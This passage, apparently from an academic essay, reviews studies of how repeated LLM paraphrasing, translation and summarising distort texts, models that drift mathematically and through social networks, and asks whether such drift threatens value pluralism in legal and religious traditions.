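Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave 20 human-written texts to six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. Each text started a 50-step chain in which the model saw only the previous output and one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 1,800 chains. They used automatic tools to measure each output's toxicity (mainly rudeness), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

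Texts that started far apart tended to become more alike. This effect was strongest when models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it, so tighter instructions reduced it. Toxicity soon fell almost to zero, while positivity changed little under rephrasing. The result of one step was often a poor predictor of later results. For example, when the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's first outputs were less toxic than those of Llama 3 8B, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

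None of these four measures would detect a lost exception. Of the four, the fall in toxicity is closest to interpretive drift, because a prophet's denunciation of the rich may be meant to sound harsh.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) mainly tested translation in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They took 450 short English passages from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news, and had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B translate each one into another language and back 100 times. The other language was French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese or Thai. They compared each English version with the original using word-overlap scores, BERTScore and FActScore, which splits a text into small factual claims and has a judge model check each one.

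Translating through French, German and Dutch distorted the texts least, and translating through Thai distorted them most. On the news passages, factual accuracy fell four to five times as steeply through Thai as through French. One story reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had fallen off and wrecked a passing car. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus had to pay. After 50, the bus received compensation. Turning a penalty into a benefit would be one of the most serious kinds of drift in a legal text.

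Chains that combined several languages lost nearly all factual accuracy. With French and Thai in each cycle, the factual score fell to 0.063 out of 1 after ten cycles. With Chinese and German as well, it fell to 0.054. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that more complex chains can distort more, but the longer cycle also contains five translations instead of three, so the loss per translation may have been no greater.

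A stricter prompt and a low temperature each reduced the distortion, at least for Llama on a sample of 30 news passages. The prompt told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail. At a temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two round trips and then held steady, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling.

Newer models also accumulate errors. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by type of expense and merging it again. After 20 edits, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. Those models date from early 2026, and newer ones now exist. The edits were much more drastic than a paraphrase, and the test did not measure values. But the results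 suggest that errors still accumulate in better models, only more slowly.

### Applying the straight line again and again

The straight line that described a single edit, with its neutral point ν and the share m of the distance that remains, also gives a simple prediction for a chain. After n passes, the distance has shrunk n times:

position after n passes = ν + mⁿ × (starting position − ν)

This example uses the 0-to-1 scale for gun laws, where a higher score means the owner's liberty has more priority over public safety. As before, m is 0.8 and ν is 0.7.

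| Passes | Text starting at 0.2 | Text starting at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

After one pass, the strict law is still recognizably strict. By the fifth pass, it has crossed the midpoint, and a reader would think it slightly favoured gun owners. The two laws start 0.70 apart and end less than 0.01 apart after 20 passes.

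Perez and colleagues fitted the same kind of line, but across a 50-step chain. Suppose half of the original distance remains after 50 steps. Then m for a single step is 0.5^(1/50), or about 0.986, so each step removes about 1.4% of the remaining distance. A test of a single step would probably miss a shift that small.

### When the simple model fails

The formula shows how fast a small, steady pull adds up, but it is much less reliable as a forecast.

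Chains can settle around more than one value. When Perez and colleagues used Llama 3, the positivity scores clustered around two. A straight line has only one neutral point, which in this case could fall between the two clusters, where few texts end up.

Other chains alternate between similar wordings. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase texts 15 times and found that each version closely resembled the one two steps earlier, even when four models took turns. One sentence about the US Senate's filibuster rule kept alternating between stopping a majority from "dominating" the minority and from "overpowering" it. The rule's purpose stayed the same, and in general the models that cycled most also preserved meaning best, so repetitive wording is not evidence of drifting values.

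*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that chains soon began repeating themselves when the model always chose the most likely token, but kept producing new sentences for much longer with random sampling. Diversity could rise or fall, depending on the temperature and the starting sentence. If each pass adds a random error with standard deviation σ and m is 0.8, the spread levels off at about 1.7σ. If m is 1, nothing pulls the text back, and the spread grows to σ√n after n passes.

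The near-zero temperature result doesn't fit the idea of a single neutral point either. The text lost a little and then stopped changing, presumably because it had reached a version that the round trip left unchanged. Different texts can settle at different versions, each close to its own original.

Early passes may also be a poor guide to later ones, so measuring the effect of ten passes requires running all ten. In the test by Laban and colleagues, GPT 5 scored 91.5% after two edits and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1%. GPT 5 finished at 48.3% and Kimi at 64.1%, but both would have ended near 40% if every later pair of edits had done the same damage as the first.

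For laws, the most important failure is that a rule disappears all at once instead of fading gradually. Once a summary omits an exception, a later model can't restore it unless it has information about the law from another source. If each pass has a 5% chance of dropping an exception, the exception has a 77% chance of surviving five passes and a 49% chance of surviving 14. For duties and exceptions, a tester should count how many remain instead of fitting a line.

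### From a chain to a network of readers

People also pass on what they have read to one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this with a mathematical model of a social network in which an AI system edits what people post. It extends a standard model from 1990, by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen. Each person i has an opinion x between 0 and 1 and updates it in steps:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

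Here xᵢ(0) is person i's starting opinion, and λᵢ is their stubbornness, the weight they keep on that opinion. The rest of the weight goes to the people they follow. Wᵢⱼ is person j's share of that remaining weight, and the shares add up to 1. The function f is the AI's edit, so people respond to edited versions of others' opinions.

If f is the straight line, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion, their contacts' actual opinions, and ν. With λ at 0.3 and m at 0.8, the weights are 30%, 56%, and 14%. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and whose opinion stays fixed.

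They also derive how much the network amplifies the edit. If everyone is equally stubborn and each person has as much influence in total as they receive, the final shift in average opinion is the average one-off shift multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose average opinion starts at 0.40. With m at 0.8 and ν at 0.7, editing everyone's post once raises the average by 0.06. With λ at 0.3, the multiplier is 1.6 and the average settles at about 0.50. If people are more easily influenced, with λ at 0.1, the multiplier is 3.2 and the average settles at 0.59. If they are more stubborn, with λ above 0.44, the final shift is smaller than the one-off shift.

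The team then simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using the shifts it had measured when Gemma 3 12B edited posts. In the simulation on abortion, the average user started opposed and stayed opposed without AI. As more users adopted the AI, the average opinion moved toward support. The effect was strongest when opinion was nearly balanced and the AI favoured the minority position. When 60% of users adopted it, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift, depending on the population.

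That is the largest ratio the team found, not a typical one, and it may be large partly because the one-off shift is small. The simulated users each edited either all of their posts with AI or none, and they never noticed the slant or pushed back against it. The simulation therefore shows only that amplification is possible. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that measuring the real effect would take a large study of users on a platform.

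Drift can also reach a whole population without any chain or network. If a million people ask the same model about the same law, each gets a first-pass summary with the same slant, so they all share the same misreading even though no drift has accumulated in the text.

### Value pluralism, monism and relativism

Value pluralism is the view that legitimate values can conflict, and that no single ranking of them is correct for everyone. The choice between strict and permissive gun laws shows how it differs from its two main rivals.

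A monist believes there is one moral truth, so if two societies in the same circumstances rank safety and liberty differently, at least one of them must be wrong. A relativist thinks each ranking is right by the standards of the society that holds it, and that there are no shared standards for judging between them. A pluralist thinks safety and liberty matter everywhere and that reasonable societies can balance them differently, but that some balances are unacceptable. For example, a pluralist can condemn a law that disarms only one ethnic group.

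Johnson and colleagues add that pluralists needn't treat all values as equal, because some may fit a particular time or situation better. Pluralists disagree about how to choose when values conflict. James Griffin proposed overarching scales for comparing values, while Joseph Raz appealed to a person's basic preferences.

People who hold any of these views have reason to dislike inaccurate summaries, since even a monist who rejects a law needs to know what it requires. Pluralists have a further reason to worry, because if there are several legitimate ways to rank values, people need to be able to see them, and seeing them could become harder even if every translation or summary is defensible.

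### The argument that drift threatens pluralism

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many readers rely on renderings of normative texts.
2. Language models lean in similar directions.
3. That lean favours some traditions over others.
4. Readers seldom check the original.
5. So differences between traditions become harder to see.

The first premise is clearly true of renderings in general. Most Christians don't read Hebrew or Greek, and few people read statutes unless they have to. It is less clear how much of this reading now goes through language models. Some people read a model's output without choosing to, because platforms add it, as YouTube does with its video summaries. A survey could settle this by asking people which law or scripture they last looked up and which version they read. General figures on AI use wouldn't be enough, since somebody who uses a model to write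 code may still read a printed Bible.

### Do models lean the same way?

The combined effect of many models depends heavily on whether they share a lean. Suppose ten equally popular models each have a lean of typical size τ. If the leans are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the average reader's version leans by only about 0.32τ. If the leans have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 0.74τ.

The best evidence that different models lean the same way is an editing experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues, in which models from several families shifted posts in largely similar directions. The researchers suggest that overlapping training data may explain the similarity.

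Broader claims that models think alike go back to *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which reported that different models give similar answers to open-ended questions but had no human answers for comparison. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), Davey, Adelöw and colleagues gave 390 prompts in 13 languages to 23 open models and compared the answers with those of about three people per prompt. Answers from two models had an average cosine similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for two people. The models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque.

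The models' answers were also about four times as long as people's, which could raise their similarity. Davey and colleagues ruled out length as the cause when comparing a model with itself, but they don't report the same check for different models.

Highly similar answers don't always express the same idea. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish the hivemind, though they don't rule it out. They did find strong convergence on one prompt. When 15 models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river.

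None of this is about values, and there is evidence on the other side. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced most of Grok's pro-life lean to one line in X's prompt, which other companies' products may not have. They also cite research finding that models tend to reflect the ideology of their developers' region. If Chinese, European and American models lean in different directions, the second premise is false for the world, but it could still be true within a country where everyone uses similar products.

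A direct test would give the same mirrored pairs of laws to models from several companies and countries, measure each model's signed drift on every pair, and calculate how strongly drift correlates across models. People should do the same task, because a difficult clause could shift models' and people's readings in the same direction.

### Which traditions gain?

The third premise is the weakest. Tests on laws haven't established an American lean, and tests on religion have found leans that vary by task. If models simply repeat the most common reading, large traditions gain at the expense of small ones.

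The World Values Benchmark, a method from Johnson's thesis, could help. It turns questions from the World Values Survey into sets of prompts, estimates how likely a model is to give each answer, and compares the result with the spread of answers in each country. This is better than asking the model for one answer, because people in the same country disagree.

The results don't always show a Western lean. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours. This is only one question and one old model, and PaLM's answers also changed with the wording, for example when the question was how "unimportant" religion was instead of how "important".

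The benchmark measures a model's own answers, which poorly predict how it edits other people's words. A researcher could adapt it by giving people from several traditions either an original text or a model's translation or summary of it, then asking which value is most important in what they read. If answers about the model's versions shifted toward the same tradition regardless of the source, that would support the third premise. If they shifted toward the most common reading of each text, the problem would be narrowing instead.

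### Checking the original

The fourth premise is plausible, particularly when the original is in a language the reader doesn't know. People may not check carefully even when they can. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers left most AI versions of their own opinions unedited.

The network model gives an idea of how much checking the original would help. Suppose a community bases its belief about what a law requires partly on the law itself and partly on its members' AI-edited accounts, with the law at 0.2, m at 0.8 and ν at 0.7. If nobody consults the law, the belief settles at 0.7. It settles at 0.52 if the law gets 10% of the weight, and at 0.36 if the law gets 30%. So a 10% weight on the law prevents just over a third of the drift, and a 30% weight prevents about two thirds.

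One expert who finds an error in a published translation can warn other readers, so they don't all have to check it themselves. When the Revised Standard Version used "young woman" in Isaiah, its critics could all point to the same page. A model's answer in a private chat may exist only once, so nobody else can correct it. This difference between models and human translators would remain even if models were just as accurate.

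An experiment could measure how often people check summaries against the original. A legal information site could show summaries with a link to each clause and record how many readers follow the links. Researchers could also plant an error in a test summary, put the original beside it, and count how many volunteers notice.

### Would differences become harder to see?

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose one tradition's text is at 0.2 and another's is at 0.8, and a model shifts both by 0.1 in the same direction. They are now at 0.3 and 0.9, still 0.6 apart. The model has misrepresented both traditions, but the difference between them is as visible as before.

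Flattening hides differences. With m at 0.8 and ν at 0.5, the same texts move to 0.26 and 0.74, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.60 to 0.48. Narrowing can also hide differences when a model gives one school's reading of a passage that several schools interpret differently.

The argument mixes two separate worries. The first is that a shared lean can make one side's values look more widely accepted than they are. The second is that flattening and narrowing can make traditions look alike, even if the model favours none of them. Some models instead make opinions sound more extreme, which would exaggerate the differences between traditions.

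Researchers could test the conclusion without knowing the cause. They could give one group of readers model-written summaries of texts from two traditions, give another group human-written summaries of the same texts, and ask both groups where the traditions disagree. If the first group misses disagreements that the second group finds, the conclusion is right for those texts.

### Human translators lean too

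One objection is that readers have always depended on translators and summarizers with views of their own. The Māori translation of the Treaty of Waitangi did more damage than most summaries will. A single human translation can also dominate for generations, as the King James Version did in English.

This is a strong reply to anyone who compares models with a perfect translator. But models could still make a difference, because human translators lean in different directions and readers often know which. A Catholic choosing a Bible, for example, can usually find out who produced it.

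The comparison should be based on what people read, not on how many translations exist. Suppose 60% of readers use translations that follow one reading of a verse and 20% use each of two others. The effective number of readings is then 1/(0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²), or 2.3. If those readers switched to models that gave the first reading 90% of the time and the second 10%, the number would fall to 1.2. If 95% of readers had instead been using one human translation, switching to the same models would increase variety. Measuring the effective number of readings before and after a community adopts AI tools would settle the dispute for that community.

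### Access, rival renderings and community tools

Models can also translate texts that no person has translated, or explain a statute to someone who can't afford a lawyer. Without the model's slightly slanted version, these readers may have nothing at all. That benefit has to be weighed against errors that people act on. An outcome test could include a third group that gets neither the original nor the model's version. If readers of the model's version make better decisions than that group, access has helped them despite the drift.

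Readers can also get rival translations quickly. Asking for a Sunni and a Shia translation of the same verse takes seconds, while comparing printed editions might take an afternoon. The metaphor experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues suggests that asking for options increases variety. Some responses listed several metaphors, although the prompt asked for one. The variety across all 750 responses was equivalent to about six equally common metaphors, compared with 1.9 among the responses that gave only one. The team also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the diversity of responses.

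Alternative renderings are often available, but most readers won't know to ask for them. Researchers could give some readers one rendering of a passage and others three renderings that experts have checked, then ask both groups a week later whether they remember that the passage is disputed.

Communities can go further and build their own tools, as the developers of some Bible apps have done. There is some evidence that training can change where texts end up after repeated passes. When Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after instruction training, the end points for length and reading difficulty had shifted. Those for toxicity and positivity had hardly changed, so it is uncertain how easily a community could change a model's values. The result may also depend on money, since a large church can pay for a model and for experts to test it, while speakers of a small language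 may have neither.

A tool built for a community can protect its tradition from distortion by outsiders and still hide disagreements within it. An evangelical app, for example, may represent evangelicals well to everyone else but give its own users only one evangelical view. Testers could check for this by comparing the tool's output with that of the model it is built on, using passages that members of the community interpret differently.

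### Convergence on shared norms

Some traditions look alike because they agree. If summaries of ten legal codes all say that murder is a crime, nothing has been lost. GPT-3's apparent success with UN texts might be another example of such agreement, although those results were weaker than they first appeared.

A formal agreement can also reflect who had the power to write it. Johnson and colleagues note that critics accuse even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of privileging Western liberal values. A model that shifts the meaning of other texts toward the Declaration might seem neutral to its developers but partisan to those critics.

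To separate genuine agreement from drift, experts from two traditions would each describe what their own original text requires and mark where they think the two texts agree. Different experts would then do the same using only the model's renderings. Agreement that both groups find is a shared norm, while agreement that appears only in the renderings came from the model, and the first group could show exactly which clauses changed.
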